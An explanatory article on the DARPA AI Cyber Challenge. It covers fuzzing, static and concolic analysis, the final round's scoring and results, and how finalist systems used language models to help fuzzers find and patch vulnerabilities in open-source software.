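# DARPA AI Cyber Challenge systems combining language models with fuzzers and program analysis

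## Background: fuzzing, program analysis and the competition

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition run from 2023 to 2025 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA asked teams to build programs that find and repair security flaws in real open-source software with no human involved. Such a program is called a cyber reasoning system (CRS). All seven teams in the final combined large language models with older tools for testing and analysing code. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) call AIxCC the largest competition to date for AI-based systems of this kind. They had access to every finalist's code and to the organisers' database, and several of them had helped build the winning system.

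A common way to measure AI hacking ability is to give a language model a task with few or no tools. The finalists' systems instead combined language models with fuzzers and program analysis, and these older tools could have achieved some of the same results alone. Judging how much the models added requires some understanding of what those tools do and where they get stuck.

### A vulnerability in eight lines of C

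A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider crash it, read private data or, in the worst case, run code of their choosing. The following C function contains one.

```c
void read_name(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char name[16];
    if (size < 2 || data[0] != 'N') return;
    size_t len = data[1];
    if (size < 2 + len) return;
    memcpy(name, data + 2, len);
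    print_name(name, len);
}
```

The function reads a record made up of the letter N, one byte that gives the length of a name, and the name itself. It rejects a record that is shorter than its stated length, but it doesn't check whether the name fits in the 16-byte buffer `name`. One byte can store any number up to 255, so a record with a stated length of 200 makes `memcpy` write 184 bytes past the end of the buffer, overwriting whatever is next to it in memory. Adding one line that returns early if `len` is greater than 16 fixes this buffer overflow.

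Turning an overflow into a working attack is a separate task, and often a long one, because compilers and operating systems now include several protections against it. AIxCC required only a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that makes the program crash or misbehave in some other detectable way. The competition also covered Java, which prevents such overflows by checking the bounds of every array. Typical Java vulnerabilities include path traversal, where a crafted file name gives access to files outside the intended folder, and command injection.

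### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on many inputs and checks for crashes. Miller and colleagues proposed the technique in 1990, as *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) recounts. Modern fuzzers differ from early ones mainly by tracking which parts of the code each input reaches and building on the inputs that reach new code.

`read_name` would normally be deep inside a larger program, so a developer writes a harness, a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's input to the part of the program under test. The manual for *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, describes the harness as a function that takes an array of bytes. In this example, the function would need only one line, a call to `read_name`. Real harnesses take more care to write because they have to tolerate empty, huge and malformed inputs, run fast, and behave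 the same way each time on the same input. A narrow harness for one file format usually works better than a broad one for several. The fuzzer never tests code that the harness cannot reach.

The fuzzer starts from one or more seeds, which form its initial corpus. In this example, the seed is a valid five-byte record containing the letter N, the number 3 and the name Bob. The fuzzer copies the seed, mutates the copy at random by flipping a bit, inserting or erasing bytes, or splicing two inputs together, and then runs the harness on it. Compiler-inserted counters record which branches the run took. If the mutation changed N to M, the function returns at its first check. No earlier input returned there, so the fuzzer adds the new input to the corpus for further mutation. It discards later inputs that only repeat the same route. Changing the 3 to 200 triggers the other early exit, because the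 record is now too short for its stated length. Eventually a mutation both lengthens the record and raises the length byte above 16, and the function's copy overflows the buffer.

Coverage doesn't help with that last step, because a name of 3 bytes and a name of 20 bytes run the same lines. Random guessing is enough here because 239 of the 256 possible length values are too large. Coverage helps a great deal when a program checks its input piece by piece. LLVM's manual has a toy program that crashes only on the input "HI!". Guessing three bytes blindly would succeed about once in 16.8 million tries. The program compares one byte at a time, so the fuzzer can keep an input that gets the H right and work on the I. In the manual's sample log, which starts from an empty corpus, the last progress line before the crash is for input 1,832.

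Many overflows do not cause a crash. If `read_name` writes one byte too many, the program may well keep running normally. Developers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stop the program and print a report when a given class of error occurs. The best known, AddressSanitizer, catches reads and writes outside a buffer and uses of memory that the program has already released. Its report gives the kind of error, the size of the access, the line of code and the chain of function calls that led there. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* manual gives the typical slowdown as a factor of two and states that the tool produces no false alarms. Much of the design of the AIxCC systems depends on this lack of false alarms, because it means that one run of the program can show whether a suspected memory error is real. A sanitizer covers only the classes of error its developers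 wrote checks for, so AddressSanitizer would not report a web service that shows one customer another customer's invoices.

Fuzzers stall at conditions that random changes to the input almost never satisfy. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) gives the example of a branch that opens only if a four-byte number equals the hexadecimal value babdcafe. A random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching, and if the program compares the whole number at once, the fuzzer can't tell when it has one byte right. Checksums are a similar obstacle, because a mutation that changes the protected bytes also has to produce the matching checksum. Fuzzers can partly overcome these obstacles by watching which values the program compares and copying them into the input, taking keywords from a dictionary, or running on a version of the program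 with the checksum test removed. Time also limits fuzzing. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time, so each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the time already spent.

### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it needs neither a harness nor an input. Many static security checks trace data through the program. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) describe how CodeQL, one of the most popular tools, does this in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*. A query specifies sources, where user-controlled data enters, and sinks, the sensitive operations that such data should not reach unchecked. CodeQL then reports the paths from sources to sinks. In `read_name`, the source is the length byte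 and the sink is the third argument of `memcpy`. The only check between them compares the length with the wrong quantity. A suitable query could flag this line in a first pass over the code, and could also flag such lines in code that no fuzzer has reached.

The weakness is false alerts. If every caller of `read_name` rejects records longer than 18 bytes, the overflow can never happen, but an analyser that looks at the function by itself still reports it. Sajadi and colleagues ran CodeQL's Java security queries on 167 project versions with known vulnerabilities. The ten noisiest queries produced 19,456 alerts that did not match the known vulnerability. The researchers reviewed 500 of the reported paths and locations by hand. In 36.6% of them, the query had missed a check or another constraint that made the code safe, and in 29.4% the code ran only in a harmless setting. Because these ten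 queries were chosen for their noise, the results overstate the problem for CodeQL as a whole, but they give a fair idea of what someone who enables all the queries has to read through.

Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran versions of the static analysers CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code, half vulnerable and half fixed. They measured how often a vulnerable snapshot drew more alerts than a fixed one, counting ties as half. Every version of every tool scored between 0.495 and 0.526, where chance would give 0.5. In one case from HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, CodeQL raised the same warning before and after the repair because the developers had fixed the problem elsewhere in the file. The test is hard because a fix often changes only a few lines and any unrelated warning in the same files also counts. It is still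 close to a CRS's task of deciding whether an alert points to a real vulnerability. Static analysis can supply a list of places to look at, but a CRS needs another method to tell which alerts are real.

### Concolic execution

Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") targets branches that random mutation fails to reach. The engine runs the program on an ordinary input and records each condition that decided a branch as an equation or inequality over the input bytes. As *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) explains, it then negates one of these conditions and passes the set to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them. Any solution is a new input that takes the other branch.

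For Bob's record, the engine collects the conditions that the first byte equals N and that the second byte plus 2 is at most 5, the size of the record. Negating the last condition gives a record with a stated length of 4 or more, which takes the early exit. The comparison with babdcafe is no harder, because the solver reads the value from the condition. An engine can also add a condition that describes the error, here that the second byte is greater than 16. If the engine keeps the record at five bytes, there is no solution, because the record cannot contain a 17-byte name. Given a 40-byte record from a fuzzer, it can choose any length from 17 to 38 and trigger the overflow.

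Concolic execution is slow because its engines emulate the program or add heavy instrumentation to it. *SynFuzz* (2019) notes that the solver also slows down as conditions accumulate along a path, which makes the method less effective than fuzzing at finding bugs in real programs. Hybrid testing, the usual compromise, leaves most of the exploration to a fuzzer and calls the concolic engine only for the hard branches, as *SAVIOR* (2019) describes.

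### OSS-Fuzz

Setting all this up for one project takes skill, and Google has supported that work for open-source software since 2016 through OSS-Fuzz, a free service. Google's *Architecture* page describes the process. A maintainer or volunteer writes harnesses and a build configuration. The service builds the project, fuzzes it, and reports any bugs it finds to the maintainers. After they fix a bug, the service checks the fix. The bug report becomes public then or after 90 days, whichever comes first. According to *Raise or Check?* (2026), OSS-Fuzz covered 1,320 projects in August 2025, built each one daily by default, and produced reports on which code its fuzzers had reached. It had helped fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page.

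Projects that have been fuzzed for years still gain new bugs because developers keep changing the code. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) cites work by Zhu and Böhme, who found that OSS-Fuzz discovered a burst of bugs when a project joined and then found new ones at a constant rate. About 77% of them came from recent commits.

The AIxCC final took its challenges from OSS-Fuzz projects. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, lists what each CRS started with: real software packages, harnesses, and build configurations with sanitizers for C and with Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java. People had therefore already done much of the preparation, so for the scored challenges the systems did not have to work out where untrusted data enters a program or write the code that delivers it.

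### What a language model adds, and why its output needs checking

A language model can read source code, including names, comments and documentation that a fuzzer doesn't use. From `read_name` it can infer that a record starts with N, that the next byte is a length and that the buffer holds 16 bytes, and it can then write a crashing input directly. It can also produce inputs in formats that random mutation would take a very long time to assemble, such as a compressed archive with a valid header and checksum. The finalists mostly used models as agents, which run in a loop where the model can call tools, such as a code search or a debugger, and see the results.

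A language model also makes mistakes. It may overlook a check in another file, invent a function, or get the general idea of an input right but miscount its bytes. In a recent study of a related task, Sajadi and colleagues gave two coding agents, running GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, a false CodeQL alert and asked them to rewrite the query so that it no longer raised that kind of alert. The agents succeeded on 56% and 62% of the tasks when they had a worked pattern to adapt. Without one, both succeeded on 28%, and only about a third of their queries compiled. Both models are newer than any available to the AIxCC finalists.

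An error rate of that size may not matter much if the model's output is easy to check. A CRS can run a proposed crash input against the sanitizer build and keep it only if the sanitizer reports an error, so a model that is right one time in ten is still useful if the CRS has the time and compute for ten attempts. Checking a repair is harder because a patch can stop the crash and pass the project's tests but still be wrong, for instance by rejecting valid records along with the dangerous ones.

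### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the AIxCC final

DARPA ran an earlier contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Fully automatic systems found, exploited and patched flaws in compiled programs that the organisers had commissioned. The programs ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system with only a handful of ways to communicate with the outside, which made them far easier to model than ordinary software. In the 2015 qualifying round, the teams together found vulnerabilities in 99 of 131 programs. Mayhem, a system from the company ForAllSecure, won the eleven-hour final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. None of the systems used language models. The one with the highest attack score paired a fuzzer with symbolic execution, much as in the hybrid testing described above.

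Some of the same people came back for AIxCC. The academic hacking team Shellphish reached both finals, and in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Tyler Nighswander of the security company Theori says he was on the winning team in 2016. The task had changed in two ways that affect what the results can show about hacking. The software was now real, with source code available. The contestants also no longer attacked one another. Each CRS worked alone on the organisers' challenges, and nobody had to write a working exploit.

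The White House announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023), promised almost $20 million in prizes and another $7 million for small businesses that wanted to compete. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would provide technology and expertise, and the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, would advise on the challenges. In March 2024 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) joined DARPA out of concern about cyberattacks on hospitals. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* puts the agency's contribution at $20 million, for prizes and for bringing the systems into use. Total prize money rose to $29.5 million.

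Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the competition, says in the podcast that many competitors initially expected little from language models and thought traditional program analysis would win, but changed their minds along the way. This is the organiser's account of its own programme, but the finished systems partly support it, since every finalist gave language models some role.

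Forty-two teams entered. The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and used five well-known projects in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and the document parser Apache Tika. DARPA (2024) reported that the entrants together found 22 of these vulnerabilities and patched 15, along with one real bug in SQLite3. Only four of the 15 patches were for Java. DARPA's announcement of the final results, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), gives the semifinal rates as 37% found and 25% patched.

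The original plan allowed for up to five finalists, but seven teams qualified and received $2 million each. Trail of Bits, Theori and Lacrosse came from industry. Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain came from universities, and Team Atlanta came from both. To collect the money, the teams had to agree to publish their systems as open source after the final.

Zhang and colleagues describe two faults in the semifinal that the organisers later corrected. A team had to supply its own PoV before its patch could count, which penalised systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery. The organisers had also prepared each project by hand, which took considerable engineering work, so they moved to OSS-Fuzz for the final.

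For the year of development in between, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per team. Kim and colleagues add that teams could also spend their own money on models during development, so the finalists did not necessarily have equal budgets for experiments. Three unscored practice rounds followed in April, May and June 2025. The scored final began on 26 June, and the systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. The newest Anthropic models available were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the results reflect the AI of mid-2025. DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on 8 August, with Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, in first place.

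## The final round: challenges, scoring and results

The final ran for 142.7 hours, divided into seven phases. In each phase the organisers sent every CRS a set of challenges, with up to eight open at once. The CRS had to build the software, search it and return its findings before each deadline. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), teams lost access to their own cloud accounts when the round opened, so they could not restart a crashed component. A CRS could use the internet only to call approved commercial models and to fetch what it needed to build and run the challenge software. Each team had up to $85,000 for computing on Microsoft Azure and $50,000 for language models. Anything a CRS submitted after exceeding either budget scored nothing.

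### The challenges

Zhang and colleagues count 53 challenges. Five had no harnesses and did not affect the score. The other 48 came from 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. Kim and colleagues, however, list 55 challenges, and *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025), a blog post by a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, mentions 60 tasks. Zhang and colleagues' count is probably better because they worked from the organisers' database.

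Sixteen of the scored challenges were full scans, in which a CRS had twelve hours to find vulnerabilities anywhere in the project that the harnesses could reach. The organisers modelled these on a developer preparing to publish a new release. The other 32 were delta scans, which lasted six hours and imitated the review of a proposed code change. Only vulnerabilities that the change introduced or exposed counted. DARPA gives the example of a configuration change that switches on existing faulty code.

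A delta scan gives a strong hint about where to look. The changes containing a planted vulnerability were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while the projects ranged from 16,000 lines to 4.9 million for Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. The organisers planted nothing in eight delta scans and seven full scans, so a CRS could earn discovery points there only by finding a zero-day, a real vulnerability unknown to the maintainers.

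The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Wireshark had 12, and the document library PDFBox had 9. The organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, taking ideas from old bugs rather than reinserting them, because the old bugs might have been in a language model's training data. The rules also barred a CRS from comparing the challenge code with its own copy of the public project, which would have exposed the organisers' edits immediately.

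In *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, describes the six vulnerabilities that the organisers planted in his project. Three use a null pointer in the code for invented network protocols, including one called "totallyfineprotocl". A fourth copies a web server's response header into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, much like `read_name`. A fifth lets outside text act as a formatting instruction, and the last reads past the end of an array during a leap second. Stenberg found them all fairly straightforward and thinks future competitions should be harder, though he did not look much at the other projects.

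His verdict holds for someone reading the code, but Zhang and colleagues report that no CRS triggered two of the six bugs. An input had to pass through a chain of transformations before reaching the faulty line, with XOR and bit shifts in one case and AES encryption with Base64 encoding in the other. A CRS earned discovery points only for an input that triggered the bug, so it could have recognised either flaw and still earned none.

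Older methods could find many of the planted vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary parallel fuzzing, without a language model, on every harness that led to a planted vulnerability, giving each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeating the experiment three times. Together, the runs found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. According to the organisers' notes, several projects contained easy bugs on purpose, to test patching and the handling of duplicates. The number of vulnerabilities a CRS found is therefore a poor measure of what its language models added.

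### How the scoring worked

A PoV earned 2 points at the start of a challenge, and its value fell steadily to 1 at the deadline. A patch earned 6 points, falling to 3. In some challenges the organisers also sent a SARIF alert, a static-analysis warning in a standard file format, and a CRS earned 1 point for judging correctly whether the alert was true. That value fell to 0.5, counting from the moment the alert went out. Eight of the 13 alerts were true. All three kinds of submission used the same time factor:

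time factor = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

A CRS could also submit a bundle linking two or all three of a PoV, a patch and an alert for the same vulnerability. A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch earned half their combined value, and including an alert added 3 points, for a maximum of 7. Linking an alert to only a PoV earned 1 point, and linking it to only a patch earned 2. An incorrect link made the bundle's value negative. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to 7, but the formula in DARPA's guide excludes the alert bonus from incorrect bundles, which limits the loss to 4 points.

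If a CRS submits a PoV 90 minutes into a six-hour delta scan and a patch after three hours, the PoV earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points and the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. A bundle linking the two adds half their sum, about 3.1, for a total of 9.4. The PoV accounts for less than a fifth of that total. The organisers based the weights on how much developer time each kind of submission would save, so the competition rewarded repair far more than discovery.

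A patch had to apply cleanly, build and pass the project's functional tests. It also had to stop every known PoV for the vulnerability, including those from other teams and the organisers. People reviewed the patches after the round. A team could score with a patch for a vulnerability that its own CRS had never triggered. It could also lose credit for a patch if a rival found an input that the patch did not stop. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), published before the results, noted that a good PoV could therefore lower a competitor's accuracy.

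### The accuracy multiplier

For each challenge, the organisers added up a CRS's points and multiplied the sum by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the number of correct submissions divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. PoVs that caused no crash counted as incorrect, and so did patches that fixed nothing and surplus patches for a bug that the CRS had already fixed. Repeated PoVs for the same bug did not count either way.

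With r = 0.9 the multiplier is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999, so the CRS loses only 0.01%. With r = 0.5 it is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, a loss of about 6%. With r = 0.4 it is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.8704, a loss of about 13%.

The formula made it worthwhile to submit a few uncertain patches, but not many. A CRS with a correct PoV, patch and bundle on one challenge would score 12 points at full value. One wrong patch would lower r to 0.75 and reduce the score by 0.05 points. Three wrong patches would reduce it by 0.75 points, still much less than the 3 to 6 points that one more correct patch would add. Twelve wrong patches would reduce it by 4.9 points.

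The accuracy multiplier decided second place. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme's manager, Andrew Carney, showed each team's points by category before the multiplier. Theori's add up to 227.0 and Trail of Bits' to 220.0. The multiplier reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points to 210.7, and Trail of Bits' by 0.6 to 219.4. Trail of Bits won $3 million for second place and Theori $1.5 million for third. Trail of Bits (2025) suspected soon afterwards, before it had the competition data, that accuracy had made the difference.

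Carney's slides also give one overall accuracy rate per team, but putting that rate into the formula doesn't reproduce the points teams actually lost. Team Atlanta used it in its account of the final and got a multiplier of about 0.90 for Theori, whose overall rate was 44.4%. That multiplier implies a loss of almost 22 points, but Theori lost 16.3. For Trail of Bits, at 89.3%, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.03 points, but the actual loss was 0.6.

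The numbers differ because the multiplier applies to each challenge separately. A CRS with ten correct submissions, worth 20 points in all, and ten wrong ones has an overall r of 0.5. If all twenty belong to the same challenge, it loses 1.25 points. If the ten wrong ones belong to another challenge, where it scores nothing, it loses no points. Zhang and colleagues found that Theori's errors, like those of all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, came mostly in bursts on a few challenges.

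Team Atlanta could also have submitted patches for suspected vulnerabilities without a PoV, but decided against it after long debate and tests on its own benchmark. It lost 0.4 points to deductions over the whole final.

### The ranking

The seven systems finished in the following order. The numbers of scoring PoVs and patches are derived from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

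| System | Team | Design approach | PoVs that scored | Patches that scored | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | Many independent bug finders and patching agents working in parallel | 43 | 31 | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | Fixed workflows designed by experts, with mid-priced models where older tools fall short | 28 | 19 | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | Theori | Language-model agents working through a list of suspected bugs | 34 | 20 | 210.7 |
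| FuzzingBrain | all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | A simple architecture running 23 separate model strategies | 28 | 14 | 153.7 |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 53 components covering the widest range of techniques | 28 | 11 | 135.9 |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | Large-scale conventional fuzzing, with models writing seeds and patches | 41 | 3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | A task distributor written in Lisp, coordinating fuzzers and several models | 1 | 1 | 9.6 |

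BugBuster's result shows how much the ranking depended on the scoring weights. It would have placed second on discovery alone, with nearly as many scoring PoVs as Atlantis and 70.4 discovery points to Atlantis's 79.7. But only three of its patches scored, largely because of a software bug in how it submitted them, and it finished sixth. Atlantis earned 78% of its total from patches and bundles.

Time decay mattered much less. Atlantis's patches earned 5.5 of the possible 6 points on average, and even BugBuster's earned 4.7. This fits DARPA's statement that teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

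The scores also don't reliably show how good the designs were. Several systems stopped working partway through the round, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. They argue that a high score is some evidence that a design worked, but a low score could result from a weak method, an outage or a poor choice of strategy.

### How many planted vulnerabilities the systems found

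At the award ceremony in August 2025, Carney announced that the seven systems had together found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities (77%) and patched 43 (61%). News reports such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* repeated these percentages, and Kim and colleagues still used the total of 70 in September.

DARPA later corrected the total from 70 vulnerabilities to 63. An editor's note on its results page attributes the change to a further review by the competition administrator. The systems had still found 54 and patched 43, so the rates rose to 86% found and 68% patched. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues, who analyse the 63, explain what was wrong with the other seven. Presumably no system had found any of those seven, since the count of 54 stayed the same.

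DARPA's page also describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities "identified", but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted vulnerabilities and 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

These totals combine the results of seven systems with separate budgets, so someone using a single CRS should expect less. Atlantis, the most successful system, had 43 scoring PoVs. Some of these may have been for zero-days, which could also score, so it found at most 68% of the planted vulnerabilities. By DARPA's initial count, the teams also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted.

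DARPA presents the results as a large advance on the semifinal rates of 37% and 25%. The systems and the models they called had certainly improved, but the organisers had also dropped the Linux kernel and the rule that tied each patch to the team's own PoV. According to lkmidas, the semifinal budgets were hundreds of times smaller. Comparing the percentages therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from better systems and how much from easier conditions and more money.

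### The study behind many of these figures

Zhang and colleagues published their study at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, in August 2026. It is the most detailed account of the final, and most of its 21 authors had a stake in the event. Six work for Kudu Dynamics, which organised the competition. Three belong to FuzzingBrain, two to Lacrosse and most of the rest to Team Atlanta. Taesoo Kim, the first author of the Atlantis report, directed the study. Its funding came from ARPA-H, which co-sponsored the competition, and from a gift by Team Atlanta.

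At least two security experts independently read the code of each system and recorded only features that were switched on in the version that ran in the final. Where a team's recollection conflicted with the code, they followed the code. They also used the teams' technical papers, a questionnaire and meetings. They sent their finished classification of techniques to all seven teams, and three confirmed it. Scores and submissions came from the organisers' database, which leaves little room for favouritism in the basic counts.

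Explaining those scores required more judgement. Teams had chosen which logs to send to the organisers, so the researchers often could not tell whether a CRS had missed a vulnerability because its methods were too weak or because something had broken. They therefore tested standard methods on each vulnerability in the laboratory. One test was the fuzzing experiment described above, which used a setup from Atlantis. In the other, two patching agents, one from Atlantis and the other Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, received a working PoV and a crash report for each vulnerability and tried to write a fix. Two experts then checked the patches that passed the automatic tests.

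The authors' ties to the winner are a reason for caution about such choices, but their main explanation for its win is unflattering. They conclude that a CRS reliably applying these standard methods would have finished in the top three, and that Atlantis led largely because it kept running.

They did not rerun each CRS with one component removed at a time, which would have been the most direct way to measure the language models' contribution. They judged this too expensive because the systems were large and used paid models heavily.

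## How language models assist fuzzers

The finalists relied on language models to very different degrees. Team Atlanta groups the tools in its system, Atlantis, by how much they depend on the model being right. In "LLM-augmented" tools, a model fills a gap in an existing technique, for example by writing starting inputs for a fuzzer. "LLM-opinionated" tools take hints from a model, such as a guess at the input format, to speed up the search. A bad hint wastes time but can't produce a false result. "LLM-driven" tools let a model explore the code as an agent and write an input meant to trigger a particular bug.

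Most of the help that models gave to fuzzers was of the augmented or opinionated kind. The models' mistakes did little harm because the fuzzer runs every input and drops the useless ones. Kim and colleagues describe how this works in the part of Atlantis that handles C programs. Its Ensembler component runs the seeds that models, fuzzers and other components propose. It keeps those that reach new code, passes on those that crash the program and discards the rest. Seeds that take longer than one second go into a separate queue for a longer run, because the competition also accepted inputs that made a program hang.

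Zhang and colleagues found that all seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel, and that FuzzingBrain's fuzzing involved little else. The other six systems took widely different approaches to fuzzing.

| Addition to ordinary fuzzing | Systems that used it | What the language model did |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus collected before the competition | Atlantis, RoboDuck, Artiphishell, BugBuster, Lacrosse | Helped match seeds to harnesses in Atlantis, Artiphishell and BugBuster |
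| New seeds | All except FuzzingBrain | Wrote seeds or scripts that produce them |
| Inputs for code the fuzzer could not reach | Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck, Artiphishell | Read the code and wrote inputs to get past the obstacle |
| Format descriptions | Atlantis, RoboDuck, Artiphishell | Wrote the descriptions |
| Dictionaries | Atlantis, Artiphishell, BugBuster, Lacrosse | Wrote the entries, in Atlantis only |
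| Feedback annotations | Artiphishell | Wrote the annotations |
| Directed fuzzing | Atlantis, BugBuster | Chose some of the targets in Atlantis |
| Concolic execution | Atlantis | Helped describe library functions before the competition |

### Starting inputs

A fuzzer that starts with a valid PDF file gets much further into a PDF reader than one that starts with random bytes. Five teams therefore collected seeds in advance from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz and GitHub. Atlantis's developers gathered seeds and test files from more than 400 open-source projects and sorted them by hand into 90 categories, such as SQL queries, JavaScript programs and HTML documents. When a challenge arrived, Atlantis used a model to read the harness and identify the kind of input it accepted. It then used a second, simple prompt to match that input to the 90 categories, and loaded the matching seeds into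 its fuzzers. A wrong match wasted some time at the start, until the fuzzers had run the unsuitable seeds and dropped them.

RoboDuck did the matching without a language model, by running the seeds and ranking them by the code they reached. Lacrosse skipped this step and loaded its samples every time.

Collected files don't help much when a harness expects a format of its own. Six systems had a model write new seeds, and in five of them it wrote Python scripts that produce the seeds. Lacrosse's model wrote the inputs directly, and Atlantis used both methods. For `read_name`, the example function with the 16-byte buffer, a script could be as short as this:

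```python
def generate(rnd):
    n = rnd.choice([0, 3, 15, 16, 17, 255])
    return b"N" + bytes([n]) + b"A" * n
```

Each call returns a valid record, and two of the six lengths overflow the buffer. The script is also more practical than a single input because the system can generate any number of seeds from one model response. Python also computes the lengths, byte order and checksums, which a model easily gets wrong when it writes bytes directly.

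Atlantis's seed generator, DeepGenerator, divides the work among several agents. One starts from the harness, follows the calls into the project's code and infers the input format. In a delta scan, another lists suspicious places in the changed code and writes a script to target them. A third scores the existing scripts by measures such as coverage and error rate and rewrites them. The system runs the scripts in a loop and sends the resulting seeds to the fuzzers through shared memory, hundreds of thousands at peak.

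Kim and colleagues compared ten-minute fuzzing sessions on Java projects with and without these seeds. Coverage rose by 2,952% in the best case, but by more than 40% in only just over a fifth of the projects. Such short sessions favour methods that give the fuzzer a quick start. The comparison doesn't show how much of the lead would remain after six or twelve hours, when a fuzzer without the seeds would have had time to reach some of the same code.

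### Getting past obstacles

Fuzzers stall at conditions that random changes rarely satisfy. Suppose a program continues only if four bytes of the input equal a fixed number. A random guess matches about once in 2³² tries, which takes about five days on average at 10,000 runs a second. The delta scans in the final lasted six hours. A model that has the source code can read the number and write it directly into the input.

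A practice-round challenge based on Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files, contained such a check. If a gzip file's header gave the modification time as 1731695077 and included a file name, the library ran that file name as a command. Jazzer, the Java fuzzer, reports a command injection when the program tries to start a command called "jazze". One of Atlantis's agents wrote a script that produced the gzip signature, set the flag for a file name, encoded the modification time as four bytes in the right order and added "jazze" as the name.

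The five-day figure overstates a model's advantage, because modern fuzzers can copy compared values into the input. Some also favour inputs that bring the two sides of a comparison closer together. Kim and colleagues explain that Jazzer's version of this feedback works when the compared value comes almost directly from the input, but much less well when the program has first hashed the value, decoded it in several steps or looked it up in a table. It also handles one comparison at a time, so it helps little when several distant conditions must hold together. In their command injection experiments, a fuzzer often failed to trigger Jazzer's report even after passing the earlier checks on a path. A model's advantage is therefore larger for chains of conditions and transformed values than for a single constant.

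Four systems used a model when the fuzzer stalled. Atlantis, for example, monitors the folder where a fuzzer saves new seeds. If none appears for two minutes, it reruns a recently added seed and records the function calls, the lines executed and the values of variables on entering and leaving the deepest function reached. The model receives this record with the current coverage and proposes changes to the seed. The developers report that some of these changes reached new branches, but they give no figures.

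The Branch Flipper in Theori's RoboDuck and the seed generator in Buttercup use coverage data to choose their targets. According to Zhang and colleagues, both concentrate on "frontier" functions, which are at the edge of the code that the fuzzer has reached. The model receives the code around the obstacle blocking the fuzzer and writes a Python script whose output should get past it. In Artiphishell, the model itself chooses the obstacle.

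### Format descriptions and dictionaries

A seed script captures one idea about the input, while a format description lets the fuzzer generate and change inputs without breaking their structure. For the record that `read_name` reads, the description would list the letter N, a one-byte number and a string whose length equals that number. The fuzzer could then lengthen the name and update the length byte in one step, instead of relying on separate mutations that happen to agree.

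Atlantis writes its descriptions in its own language, Testlang, which uses the common data format JSON so that models can write it easily. A component called the Harness Reverser removes code from the harness that the compiler leaves out of the build, then gives the harness to the model. The model can request more functions from the project and returns a description, which may cover only part of the format. It can add Python code for parts that are awkward to describe, such as compressed data, or use an existing generator for a well-known text format.

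The system checks that the description follows the rules of the language and runs the Python code to see whether it works. The model also has to predict which lines of source code the new inputs will reach. After some fuzzing, the model receives results showing which of those lines the inputs reached and which crashes they caused, and it revises the description. The model can dismiss a warning as irrelevant, and the system then stops repeating it.

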